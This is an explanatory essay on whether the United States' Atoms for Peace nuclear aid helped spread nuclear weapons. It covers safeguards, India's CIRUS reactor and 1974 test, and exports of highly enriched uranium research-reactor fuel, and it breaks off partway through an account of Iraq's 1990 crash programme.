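# Whether sharing civilian nuclear technology under Atoms for Peace helped spread nuclear weapons, and what that implies for sharing AI

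## What Atoms for Peace offered, and why civilian technology can serve weapons

Atoms for Peace was a United States programme of nuclear aid and trade that grew out of President Dwight D. Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The United States gave or sold reactors, reactor fuel, training and technical knowledge to dozens of countries, which promised in return to use them only for peaceful purposes. Canada, Britain, France and the Soviet Union soon ran their own supply programmes. Scholars and officials have argued for decades about whether this aid helped nuclear weapons to spread, and people who want to share artificial intelligence with other countries on similar terms have now taken an interest in the debate.

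Most recipients of civilian nuclear aid never built a bomb, but some of the states that did had used such aid along the way. Peter Lavoy's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace* (Arms Control Association, 2003) lists Israel, India and Pakistan as recipients that diverted American assistance to military ends. It also lists Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea as cases where controls that began under the same programme detected and stopped a diversion. Counting the recipients that built bombs doesn't show whether the aid helped spread weapons, because those countries might have succeeded on their own or with another supplier's help, and the recipients that stayed without weapons may never have wanted them.

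### From secrecy to supply

The United States had previously tried to keep nuclear technology from other countries. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 imposed secrecy on the nuclear programme and in effect banned nuclear exports, while the government tried to buy up the world's uranium. These measures did not stop the Soviet Union from exploding its first atomic bomb in 1949 and testing a thermonuclear device in August 1953.

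Eisenhower started from that fact. In the address, which the Eisenhower Library publishes as *Atoms for Peace* (1953), he told the Assembly that the knowledge of how to make atomic weapons would spread from a few nations to others, "possibly all others", and that no numerical advantage in weapons could prevent the damage of a surprise attack. He proposed that the governments with nuclear stockpiles, including the Soviet Union, give some of their uranium and fissile material (material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction) to a new International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would guard this "bank" of material and distribute it for use in medicine, agriculture and electricity generation. Contributions would draw material away from weapons, and one of the plan's four stated aims was to begin reducing the destructive power of the world's stockpiles. Eisenhower saw it as an advantage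 that the plan could start without a complete system of worldwide inspection, which the great powers had failed to agree on.

The disarmament half of the idea failed. In a secret progress report to the National Security Council, the State Department and AEC (1957) conceded that Moscow had not accepted the pooling of weapons material. (The AEC was the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme.) The American arsenal grew from 1,005 weapons to more than 20,000 in Eisenhower's eight years in office. Only the distribution of peaceful technology survived from the speech, without the stockpile reductions that were supposed to accompany it.

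Distribution under Atoms for Peace required a new law, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*. The U.S. Congress passed it that August, making it a goal of policy to share the benefits of peaceful atomic energy with cooperating nations as widely as technology and defence would permit. Under Section 123, cooperation could begin only after the president had found in writing that the agreement posed no unreasonable risk to American security and a congressional committee had had the text for thirty days. The other country had to guarantee that it would maintain the agreed safeguards, not pass on what it received without authorization, and not use "any material to be transferred" for atomic weapons, research on them or any other military purpose.

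That last guaranty covered only the uranium that crossed the border. It did not cover plutonium that the recipient might make by running a reactor on that uranium, or anything the recipient's engineers learned. Section 144 let the president authorise the sharing of classified data on reactor development, and even on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, so long as the data did not concern the design or fabrication of weapons. Congress therefore allowed the sharing of much of the knowledge needed to make weapon material.

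Individual agreements could require more than the statute did, and American policy "ordinarily" required recipients to send used fuel back to American plants for processing. But in 1957 the State Department and AEC told the Council that its stated objective dealt only with the diversion of material the United States had provided, and that material produced with American fuel and equipment was at least as important. The law now covers both kinds of material. According to *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), the current section 123 ordinarily requires a state without nuclear weapons to accept international safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, get approval before reprocessing material produced in supplied reactors, and return what it received on demand if it explodes a nuclear device.

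The first offers were modest. The *Special Report on the U.S. Program to Develop Peaceful Uses* (1954) listed a reactor school at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, courses in the use of radioactive isotopes at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and help for friendly countries in building research reactors, which are used for neutrons, training or isotopes rather than electricity. A large United Nations conference at Geneva followed in 1955. By February 1957 the United States had negotiated 43 bilateral agreements. It had power-reactor agreements with eight countries and was discussing them with fifteen more, including Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. The president had set aside 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, for distribution abroad. The United States had already committed about 11,200 kilograms of it through agreements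 and a pledge to the new international agency.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took shape more slowly. Governments unanimously approved its creation in October 1956, and it began work the next year to promote nuclear energy and discourage the spread of weapons, according to Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower*. It never became the large bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had proposed in his speech, but it did become a channel for aid. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* reported that American assistance reached Finland and Yugoslavia through the agency in 1960. The IAEA also became responsible for safeguards, the accounting and inspection meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material from peaceful use. Safeguards existed mostly on paper at first. When the two departments reported in early 1957, nobody had yet carried out an inspection under an American bilateral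 agreement.

### Why Washington did it

The 1957 report lists six objectives: to keep the American lead in peaceful nuclear technology, develop that technology in friendly countries, bind the "free world" together, head off a Soviet success in the same field, secure access to foreign uranium and, last, prevent diversion. According to the report, the programme also made the American position on weapons testing more acceptable abroad, an effect it describes as substantial but not measurable.

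Trade mattered too, though more for expected sales than for current income. By 1957, about a dozen American companies were offering research reactors for export, and another eight were selling design and construction services. Business in power reactors was slower, and no foreign buyer had yet asked the U.S. Export-Import Bank for a loan to build one.

The hope of control is the motive most relevant to what came later. Eisenhower's officials believed that nuclear knowledge would spread anyway and that a supplier could attach conditions to it. They thought the programme's greatest achievement so far might be making other governments aware that peaceful nuclear activity needed international control. In September 1955 Isidor Rabi, the physicist who chaired the AEC's advisory committee, warned the State Department that without effective controls even a country like India would turn to weapons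 once it had some plutonium. The Arms Control Association essay concludes that officials generally understood the risk but overestimated their ability to manage it, and then failed to enforce their own rules strictly.

### Two routes to fissile material

Rabi's worry rested on physics. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235 and 99.3% uranium-238, and no one can make a bomb from it in that form. A state has two main ways to get fissile material, and both require equipment that a civilian industry also uses.

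The first is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium (LEU), which has less than 20% uranium-235 and usually only a few percent. At 20% and above the material counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons programmes have generally wanted about 90%. The same kind of plant can make all of these, and making reactor fuel is a long step towards making weapons material because most of the unwanted atoms are removed by that stage. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. To reach 4%, an operator must remove 825 of the other atoms, leaving 175. At 20% only 35 atoms remain, and at 90% about eight. Real plants also lose some uranium-235 in their waste, but these proportions are roughly right.

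The second route is to make plutonium in a reactor. When uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron, it decays in two steps into plutonium-239, which is fissile. Any reactor that burns ordinary uranium fuel therefore makes plutonium, whatever its owner intends. The plutonium stays in the intensely radioactive used fuel until someone separates it chemically, which is called reprocessing. Reprocessing too has a civilian purpose, since plants can mix the recovered plutonium into new reactor fuel. Some reactors can run on natural uranium because they use heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. A country with such a reactor can make plutonium without enriching uranium or relying on a supplier to enrich it.

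Civilian and weapons technology overlap only partly, because turning fissile material into a working weapon takes further skills that a power programme does not teach directly. But inspectors count the fissile material, which the IAEA measures in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is the approximate amount at which the agency cannot rule out the possibility of a nuclear explosive. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal components.

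| Material | One significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds |
| HEU, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds |
| Plutonium or HEU in used fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months |
| LEU or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

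These times assume that the state has already built and tested every plant it needs and has the rest of the device ready, so they are closer to a worst case than to a forecast. The quantities allow for losses in processing, and a weapon could require less. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms of plutonium, half the IAEA figure, and that adopting the lower number would require the IAEA to inspect about twice as often. Because the IAEA is short of money, the extra cost makes any change politically charged among its member states. The IAEA figures of 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU are still the common standard.

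The 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235 that Washington offered for export equal about 267 significant quantities at the rate for low-enriched uranium. With few exceptions, however, the material was to be enriched to no more than 20%. To reach the level weapons builders wanted, a recipient would have needed an enrichment plant, which the United States did not sell. The United States also offered to buy back plutonium made from its fuel, at $12 a gram. How well these limits held has to be judged case by case.

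### The warning of 1946 and the Wohlstetters

This was already known in 1953. Seven years earlier, a group under Dean Acheson, then undersecretary of state, and David Lilienthal, later the first chairman of the AEC, had studied how the world might control atomic energy. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as the Atomic Archive titles the published text, concluded that peaceful and military development are for much of their course "interchangeable and interdependent". If nations were free to develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes and merely promised not to build weapons, the only assurance would be their good faith. Rivals would doubt it, and that doubt would give each of them a reason to cheat first.

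The group thought inspection could not fill the gap. A single gaseous diffusion plant, the enrichment technology of the day, would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. They would have to understand the technology as well as the operators did to recognise a new method of evasion. But constantly checking for bad faith would put off the experts the work needed. The group wanted an international authority to take over the dangerous activities from national governments, which would leave inspectors with a smaller and simpler job. The United States put a modified version of this plan to the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Atoms for Peace then went ahead with the arrangement that Acheson and Lilienthal had called unsafe, which combined national ownership, a promise of peaceful use and some inspection.

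In *Perspective on Nuclear Energy* (1968), the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter said there was a "massive overlap" between civilian nuclear technology and weapons production, and that expanding civilian use generally made bombs "easier, quicker and cheaper" to get. He was speaking in December 1967 at a University of Chicago lunch celebrating 25 years since the first controlled chain reaction. Civilian technology had brought weapons closer, although the early rhetoric had promised that peaceful uses would displace military ones.

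Wohlstetter's most original argument concerned plants built without foreign suppliers. India was planning to build a natural-uranium reactor at Madras on its own, with no foreign inspection. Its experience with inspected Canadian and American reactors would plainly help it do so. Safeguards can cover material and equipment, but not what an engineer has learned. Wohlstetter also doubted the benefits for poor countries. Power reactors needed a great deal of capital, ran best at very large sizes and suited places with concentrated industrial demand, conditions that fit the United States much better than most recipients.

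He warned that there might be a million bombs' worth of civilian plutonium soon after 2000 if breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they burn, spread as fast as the AEC expected, but they did not. He made more cautious claims about the spread of weapons themselves. Only four countries had exploded a nuclear device since the first American test, far fewer than forecast in 1960. He thought this was largely because countries that could have built weapons did not feel threatened, trusted another country to protect them or thought the cost too high. So even this early critic did not treat civilian aid as the main cause of proliferation. He and the historian Roberta Wohlstetter wrote on nuclear questions for many years afterwards, and *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) collects their work.

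The condition that worried him is now called latency, the ability to build a weapon without having decided to build one. *Latent Proliferation* (Feiveson, 1972), a doctoral thesis on the security implications of civilian nuclear power, was an early use of the idea. Breakout is a quick move from permitted activity to a forbidden capability, and breakout time is how long that move takes. The conversion times in the table show how much a country's permitted holdings affect its breakout time. A state with a store of separated plutonium, all of it declared and inspected, could be weeks from having weapon components if its other preparations were complete. A state with the same plutonium still in used fuel, and no reprocessing plant, would first have to build the plant. Aid can therefore raise a country's latency without anyone breaking an agreement.

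### How aid could matter, and how to test it

Much of the disagreement about Atoms for Peace comes from treating several different effects as one. The most obvious effect is that aid may supply a reactor, fuel, heavy water or trained people that a weapons programme later uses. This includes Wohlstetter's indirect case, in which people apply experience from an inspected plant to an uninspected one.

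Aid may also create an interest in weapons. Argentina, Brazil and Pakistan had no nuclear programme before the American offers, and the Arms Control Association essay argues that those offers made them want one. The United States also promoted the technology to the public, and nearly two million people saw its exhibit at the New Delhi trade fair in late 1955, which included a reactor diagram 30 feet high. A new atomic energy commission gives a country a group of scientists with budgets to defend and access to ministers, and some of those scientists may come to favour a bomb. This effect is harder to prove than the transfer of a reactor, because interest in weapons usually has other sources, especially a hostile neighbour.

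A civilian programme also provides political cover where peaceful and military work look alike, because it gives a government an innocent reason to buy, build and recruit. In January 1955 Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic energy programme, asked an American diplomat for technical information on the effects of nuclear explosions. Officials in Washington refused but did not suspect that he was seeking a weapon.

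Supplying civilian technology can also help prevent the spread of weapons. It puts inspectors and foreign engineers inside a country's programme, where they may notice a change of purpose. It also gives the supplier something to withhold, though this leverage lasts only as long as the recipient needs further deliveries. Recipients understood this. According to the 1957 progress report, India, and to a lesser degree Japan, was reluctant to depend too closely on the United States, and both seemed to be planning for nuclear material free of outside control.

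Weighing these effects against each other requires estimating what the recipient would have had without the aid, and how much later. Suppose a state explodes a device fifteen years after it receives a reactor. If it would have needed eighteen years alone, the aid saved it three. If another supplier would have sold it a similar reactor a year later on the same terms, the aid saved it about one year. If it would never have started without the aid, the device exists only because of the aid. Leonard Weiss, a critic quoted in the Arms Control Association essay, makes this kind of comparison when he argues that Atoms for Peace sped up proliferation by giving some states more advanced arsenals than they would otherwise have had. The essay accepts his claim as correct but incomplete, because without the programme there might also have been no IAEA, no system of safeguards and a weaker norm against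 new nuclear states.

The test must apply as strictly to the benefits as to the harms. A supplier's leverage is no benefit if the recipient never wanted a bomb, and it is a smaller benefit if the supplier created the danger that it later removed. Correlations need the same caution, because states already interested in weapons may seek more aid (a selection effect).

It also matters who else was likely to supply the technology. Fear of Soviet competition was a leading reason for the American programme. Yet in early 1957 the State Department and AEC reported that Moscow had offered nothing beyond isotopes and training to countries outside the Soviet bloc, other than China, Yugoslavia and Egypt. For most countries in those first years, the realistic alternatives to an American reactor were to get one from Canada or Britain, or to wait.

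## India's CIRUS reactor and the 1974 explosion

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the desert at Pokhran in Rajasthan. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay that Canada had given India for peaceful use and that used American heavy water. In *Stopping the Indian Bomb*, Milhollin (1987) called India the first and only country to have exploded a bomb made from "peaceful" nuclear imports. But the explosion came eighteen years after the gift, and in that time India built or bought elsewhere much of what it needed.

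### A Canadian reactor and American heavy water

Homi Bhabha, who ran India's atomic energy programme until his death in 1966, sought reactors from several countries at once. Britain was the first to help. It sent engineering drawings and fuel for a small reactor in late 1954, and Indian engineers had the reactor, called Apsara, running by August 1956, as Sarkar (2022) recounts in *Ploughshares and Swords*, a history of the Indian programme. At one megawatt, Apsara could make only laboratory amounts of plutonium. Bhabha also wanted a heavy-water reactor of about five megawatts, but the British were not eager to supply one.

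Canada offered a reactor eight times that size. Its state nuclear company wanted to enter the Indian market, and the government could pay through the Colombo Plan, the Commonwealth's development aid scheme. The two governments signed an agreement on 28 April 1956, which the archive entry *CIRUS Reactor* summarises. Canada would provide a 40-megawatt NRX reactor, a Canadian research design that Taiwan also bought later. Canada would pay for the design, manufacture and supervision, send experts and train Indian staff. India would provide the site, labour and local materials, and it promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. The agreement left the fuel to a later arrangement.

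A reactor of this kind needs heavy water to slow its neutrons, and Canada had already committed most of its supply to others, so India bought the water from the United States. In January 1956, according to its minutes, the Atomic Energy Commission (1956) approved an Indian request for 11 short tons "for use in an NRX-type reactor", on top of 10 tons it had already authorised. It found the sale to be in the interest of American national security. The total, about 19 metric tonnes, cost India nearly $1.2 million at $28 a pound. The Commission required India to use the water in its research reactor programme and to keep it within Indian jurisdiction. CIRUS was an NRX-type reactor, and American officials later treated the water as belonging to it, but Sarkar assigns the water to Zerlina, a much smaller reactor that India built itself.

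CIRUS first sustained a chain reaction in 1960 and reached full power in 1963, according to *Slow Release*, historian Anderson's account of how the records of these events came to light.

| Part of the path to the explosion | Foreign contribution | Indian contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Canadian design, equipment, supervision and training | Site, labour and local materials |
| Fuel | Up to 100 Canadian fuel elements | The other fuel elements |
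| Heavy water | About 19 tonnes from the United States | Domestic water added later |
| Reprocessing plant | Designs from an American company | Construction, adaptation and operation |
| Explosive device | None on record | Design, components and test site |

### How much plutonium the reactor could make

Splitting about one gram of uranium-235 releases one megawatt-day of heat, which is what a one-megawatt reactor gives off in a day. In a natural-uranium reactor, each megawatt-day also leaves roughly 0.9 grams of new plutonium in the fuel. Research reactors stop often for experiments and repairs, so a fair range for CIRUS is operation for 50% to 80% of the year:

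- 40 megawatts × 365 days × 0.5 × 0.9 grams = about 6.6 kilograms a year
- 40 megawatts × 365 days × 0.8 × 0.9 grams = about 10.5 kilograms a year

CIRUS would produce more than 8 kilograms of plutonium, the IAEA's "significant quantity", in any year when it ran at full power more than about 61% of the time. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms. The gift of one research reactor therefore gave India the means to make about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year.

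Nobody outside the Indian programme knows the true output. The physicist M. V. Ramana, who has spent decades estimating it, explains in *The Inaccessible Archive* (2022) that the reactor's power is public but its shutdowns are secret, so an outsider can calculate the maximum output but has to guess how far the actual output fell below it. In January 1972 State Department analysts judged that India could produce 20 to 30 weapons. That fits the arithmetic above only if the reactor had run well since 1963 and each weapon needed much less than 8 kilograms.

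### The Trombay reprocessing plant

India decided in 1958 to build a reprocessing plant at Trombay, the site of the reactor, to separate this plutonium from the used fuel. The next year Bhabha bought designs from Vitro International. Vitro's parent company had worked on plutonium plants for the American wartime bomb project, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 had allowed companies like it to start selling their knowledge. Sarkar notes that the sale was legal and uncontroversial at the time.

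Indian engineers then had to turn the designs into a working plant. S. V. Kumar, who joined the project in 1959 straight from the programme's training school, described the work in *Reprocessing in India* (2007). The team tested its extraction columns for two years, and Kumar put together the plutonium purification cell from a flow sheet because the piping drawings were too dense to follow. The plant began work in mid-1964 and could process 30 tonnes of fuel a year, though welds later failed in the hot acid. At the opening, Bhabha said that Indian scientists and engineers had designed and built the plant entirely by themselves, which ignored Vitro's part. Because India had built it, no foreign government had a right to inspect it.

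Bhabha had a civilian reason for wanting plutonium. India has little uranium but a great deal of thorium, which can be converted into reactor fuel. He planned to start with natural-uranium reactors, use their plutonium in breeder reactors, and end with reactors that ran on thorium. India later pursued this plan, but it had plutonium long before it had a breeder reactor to use it in. Its first breeder, a small test reactor, started only in the mid-1980s.

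American intelligence noticed the mismatch immediately. In May 1964 Thomas Hughes, who headed the State Department's intelligence bureau, sent the secretary of state a memorandum, *Indian Nuclear Weapons Development*, citing a report that India was changing the reactor's core every six months. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 turns into plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and makes a bomb harder to design. Six months was unusually short for research but was well suited to producing weapons material. Hughes allowed that India might be changing the fuel to train its operators, but he could find no technical need for the plutonium separation plant. India could buy small amounts of plutonium for research cheaply, and the United States would probably reprocess the fuel from India's first power station.

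Even so, Hughes thought that India had probably not decided to build a weapon. No one had found a weapons laboratory, and Indian scientists weren't publishing on the relevant subjects or asking foreign colleagues about them. The plant cost only about $7.5 million, so India could have built it for prestige and out of dislike for foreign controls. He concluded that India had made the first in a series of decisions, to have uninspected weapons-grade plutonium available on demand.

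### What India had promised

India's promises to Canada and the United States both depended on the phrase "peaceful purposes", but neither supplier had defined it or obtained a right to inspect the reactor. The IAEA did not yet exist when the parties signed, and Bhabha campaigned against its safeguards while governments were negotiating its statute. He objected that only countries that needed the agency's help would be inspected.

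Canada had a second chance to ask for inspection when the reactor was nearly ready and needed fuel. The State Department's *Safeguards* (1960), a secret memorandum, records the terms Canada accepted. In April 1960 a Canadian diplomat, Harry Williamson, showed an American official a letter to Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru, but would not let him keep a copy. Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements. India would keep the records, inspect itself and count the elements once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but only of plutonium from Canadian fuel. According to the letter, no one could tell this plutonium apart from plutonium made in Indian fuel in the same reactor.

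The American replied that in his view the Canadians had no safeguards at all. Williamson said off the record that he completely disagreed with the arrangement. The head of Canada's nuclear company had negotiated the original deal with Bhabha without telling the foreign ministry, and by the time safeguards came up, Canada was too committed to insist on them.

The promise also did not rule out an explosion that India could call peaceful. During the 1960s the United States itself was studying how to use nuclear explosives to dig harbours and break up rock, although a peaceful nuclear explosion is physically indistinguishable from a weapon test. American intelligence analysts noted in a special estimate of October 1965 that India might present an underground test as peaceful. The estimate is one of forty documents that Richelson (2006) published in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*.

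Both suppliers tried to close the gap before India used it. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974) refers to an American note of 16 November 1970 that named CIRUS. David Schneider, the senior American diplomat in New Delhi on the day of the test, summarised the note in a cable, *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974). It had said that the United States would not consider the use of CIRUS plutonium in an explosive peaceful, whatever the purpose. He added that India "of course" disagreed.

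At about the time of the American note, Canadian officials stopped receiving Indian statistics on plutonium production. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau then directly warned India not to use Canadian plutonium for any kind of nuclear device. Neither Canada nor the United States got India to accept its interpretation in writing, but both kept cooperating with India while the question was unresolved.

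India therefore knew how its suppliers interpreted the promise, but it had never agreed with them. Schneider found no signs of deceit in Indian officials' public statements. Indira Gandhi, the prime minister, had said in 1973 that her scientists were studying the peaceful uses of nuclear explosions. The nature of the device has weakened India's case most. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Joseph Cirincione of the Carnegie Endowment wrote in 2006 that India by then admitted it had tested a weapon design.

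### Why the test surprised Washington

American agencies had followed India's nuclear capability since at least 1958, but they did not anticipate the explosion. The intelligence community's staff examined this failure in a July 1974 post-mortem, published in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). They concluded that India had been a low priority and that analysts had communicated poorly with each other and with the people who ran spies and satellites. Each group assumed that the "other guy" was looking for hard evidence of India's intentions. Reporting on the subject fell off in the twenty months before the test, and nobody asked the photographic analysts to search existing satellite images for a test site.

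The Americans had good clues. In June 1972 a Japanese diplomat, Ryohei Murata, told them that India had decided to test and would do it in the Thar Desert. He was right about the place and nearly right about the decision, but they discounted his view because it was not his ministry's official position. In a formal estimate that August, analysts judged that India could produce a device within a few days to a year of deciding to, and put the chance that it had decided at "roughly even". According to the post-mortem, the evidence had justified odds of 60 to 40. The historian George Perkovich writes that Gandhi approved the final preparations in September 1972.

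The foreign experts who worked with the Indian programme gave only partial warning of the test. In the spring of 1973 John Pinajian, the American Atomic Energy Commission's scientific representative there, told the Bombay consulate that India might well have decided to test. He had become suspicious because he was denied access to key people and laboratories. The consul passed this on but called it "subjective and impressionistic", and the agencies did not follow it up. Close contact could also mislead. Lorne Gray, the Canadian nuclear chief who had done business with India for years, assured American diplomats in March 1972 that there was no chance of a test while Gandhi and her atomic energy chairman, Homi Sethna, were in office. He also thought a device would take three or four years to prepare. Other Canadian officials, working from India's ability to make plutonium, estimated no more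 than a year.

### Canada stops its aid

Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India after the explosion. This hurt the Indian power programme, which was using Canadian designs and equipment for two reactors in Rajasthan. Early in 1975 Canadian officials began secret talks on resuming cooperation, without telling their allies, but the cabinet split and the talks failed. India refused to give the wider promises that Canada wanted and accepted an expensive delay to the second Rajasthan reactor instead. The Soviet Union sold India fuel and equipment. It insisted on safeguards for them, but the sales made it easier for India to defy Canada. The cut-off gave Canada no control over the plutonium India already had, or over a reactor that Indian staff could run without help.

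The United States said as little as possible. Anderson found that the State Department had instructions, probably from Henry Kissinger, to avoid "needless criticism" of India, and that officials kept quiet about the American heavy water to prevent questions in Congress. When questioned, the department argued that India had mixed the American water with its own, so no one could say conclusively which water had helped make the plutonium. That argument is weak, given Milhollin's figures. CIRUS started with only American heavy water, and a reactor of this kind loses about 0.3% of its heavy water a year. At that rate, about 96% of the original water would still have been in the reactor in 1974, unless India had deliberately removed it.

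### Whether India could have done it alone

Milhollin argued that foreign aid was decisive, because almost every essential nuclear facility in India was an import, a copy of an import or built to foreign designs. The record of India's own reactors supports him. Of the three research reactors India had by 1961, only CIRUS could make plutonium in quantity. The first large reactor India built for itself, at Madras, was a copy of the Canadian design for Rajasthan. It was under construction by 1969 but did not start until 1983. Dhruva, a larger version of CIRUS, followed in 1985. Even then, India was so short of heavy water that Milhollin believed it had secretly imported about 100 tonnes from China or diverted that amount from inspected stocks.

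Others think Bhabha's programme would have reached the same point in another way, and much of Sarkar's evidence supports them. Bhabha deliberately bought from many suppliers so that none could control him, and he saw the military uses from the beginning. In 1955 he told the United Nations conference in Geneva that the power industry would give many nations fissile material, from which a bomb was "a relatively small step". If Canada had refused him, he could have turned to other suppliers. In the early 1960s France offered India two natural-uranium power reactors with no safeguards, and in 1964 Sweden was negotiating to sell it a heavy-water reactor. Williamson said Canada had accepted the weak fuel agreement because India would otherwise have finished CIRUS itself and loaded it with Indian fuel. But Canada had nearly completed the reactor by then, and the Canadians feared it would fail if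 India did so.

India was separating plutonium from 1964, but according to Perkovich's reconstruction, serious work on the components of a device began only in the spring of 1972. For about eight years, then, a shortage of plutonium was not holding India back, and any source in full operation by about 1970 could have supplied the 1974 test. Another supplier could easily have met that date. India, working alone from 1956, might well have missed it, since it would have had fourteen years, about as long as it later needed to build the Madras plant with a Canadian design to copy. A country that had firmly decided on a bomb could have built a simple graphite reactor sooner, in perhaps four or five years, but India had not made that decision.

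The gift therefore brought India within reach of a bomb sooner, probably by several years, but it is less certain that the explosion happened earlier as a result. The gift may also have affected the decision to test. After China's first nuclear test in October 1964, Bhabha could tell the public that India was eighteen months from a device. A government that already had plutonium could see a test as a cheap and fairly quick project. Without CIRUS, Gandhi might have had to approve a reactor with no convincing civilian purpose and then wait years for it.

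A middle course would have been to supply the same reactor but require inspections. Bhabha might have accepted this, as his conduct over Tarapur suggests. Tarapur was the power station that the United States agreed in 1963 to build north of Bombay. He fought the American safeguards for a year and then gave in, largely because the offer came with an $80 million loan. He told a French minister that, between a French reactor and an American one, he preferred whichever he "did not have to pay for". Canada and the United States both had something to bargain with in 1956, because Canada was offering a reactor as aid and the United States controlled scarce heavy water, though they would have had to run the inspections themselves.

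Inspection could have missed some diverted material. Canada's nuclear regulator thought in 1972 that India could easily divert enough for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses. Milhollin put the measurement error at a reprocessing plant as high as 10% in practice. For CIRUS, that would be about one kilogram a year at most, so India would have needed six to eight years of hidden losses to collect enough for one device. It would have had barely enough time to do that by 1974, and it could not have built up a stockpile that way.

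### Later use and closure

After the 1974 test, India made no basic decision to produce weapons until the 1980s, but CIRUS kept making plutonium in the meantime. It was the weapons programme's main source of plutonium until the Dhruva reactor took over, and the analyst Leonard Spector estimated that it had produced a quarter to a third of India's military stockpile, according to Arms Control Wonk's *CIRUS* (2005). Some of its plutonium also went into India's breeder test reactor, the kind of civilian use that Bhabha had described.

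The old promise became awkward again in 2005, when India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities in return for renewed nuclear trade, which its suppliers approved in 2008. Listing CIRUS as civilian would have let inspectors into a site that also housed Dhruva, while listing it as military would have openly declared a Canadian gift to be a weapons plant. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh avoided both by promising to close it. *Canada studying CIRUS shutdown, Nordic countries play safe ahead of NSG meeting* (Ramachandran, 2011) quotes him as saying that India was doing this "rather than allow intrusive inspections" at a site important to national security. The Lokmat Times' *Congress shut down CIRUS reactor in 2010 under US pressure* reports that the government told parliament in 2009 that the reactor was near the end of its useful life, while critics blamed American pressure. Operators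 shut it down on 31 December 2010, fifty years after it first ran.

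## Highly enriched uranium fuel for research reactors

From the late 1950s, suppliers also exported research reactors that ran on highly enriched uranium (HEU). These reactors made very little plutonium, but their fuel was already usable weapons material when it arrived, whereas India had to run CIRUS for years and reprocess its fuel to get weapons material.

The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) compares two 40-megawatt reactors, the same size as CIRUS. The one that runs on natural uranium makes about 8 kilograms of plutonium a year. The one that runs on weapons-grade uranium makes less than 100 grams, but it needs about 30 kilograms of fresh HEU a year. A government that took the fresh fuel would have to extract the uranium chemically, but this is much easier than reprocessing spent fuel because unused fuel is only faintly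 radioactive.

### Why suppliers switched to HEU

When the United States first offered research reactors abroad in 1955, it limited their fuel to 20% enrichment, although its own research reactors typically ran on weapons-grade uranium. In 1958 it began exporting highly enriched uranium (HEU) as well, mainly to improve the performance of foreign reactors.

Scientists use a research reactor for its neutrons, which come from splitting uranium-235. Packing more uranium-235 into a given space allows a smaller core and a more intense stream of neutrons. The aluminium-based fuels of the time could hold only a limited amount of uranium, but a gram of uranium at 93% enrichment contains 4.65 times as much uranium-235 as a gram at 20%. Raising the enrichment was a cheaper way to add uranium-235 than developing a denser fuel. By the mid-1960s most reactors with aluminium-based fuel ran on HEU, including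 many that could have used low-enriched uranium (LEU). Some operators later said they had never considered anything else.

By 1996 the United States had exported about 25.6 tonnes of HEU for peaceful use, according to the Department of Energy. This HEU contained 18.6 tonnes of uranium-235, or 744 of the IAEA's significant quantities. Exports went to thirty-four countries and peaked at more than 2.5 tonnes in 1967. Almost all of the HEU went to Canada, Japan and western Europe, so the total overstates the danger of new nuclear states. But Argentina, Brazil, Iran, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan received smaller amounts.

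The Soviet Union supplied its customers with fuel enriched up to 80%, France sold HEU to Iraq, and China later exported small reactors that ran on it. By about 1980, more than 150 research reactors in over 35 countries used HEU, according to an international study quoted in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

### Iraq's crash programme

Iraq came closer than any other known recipient to making a bomb from this fuel. It belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection. In 1976 Iraq bought a 40-megawatt research reactor, Osirak, from France. Israel bombed the reactor in 1981, before it had started. A small French companion reactor and a five-megawatt Soviet reactor, both fuelled with HEU, survived at Tuwaitha, the nuclear research centre near Baghdad.

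In August 1990, about two weeks after invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered their scientists to take this fuel and build a bomb within six months. David Albright (1997), in *Iraq’s Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, reconstructed the plan from documents, interviews and his own part in the inspections. Iraq meant to use 175 fuel elements:

| Fuel | Original enrichment | Uranium | Uranium-235 |
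|---|---|---|---|
| French, unused | 93% | 0.4 kg | 0.4 kg |
| French, lightly used | 93% | 11.9 kg | 11.0 kg |
| Soviet, unused | 80% | 13.7 kg | 11.0 kg |
| Soviet, heavily used | 80% | 13.5 kg | 10.8 kg |
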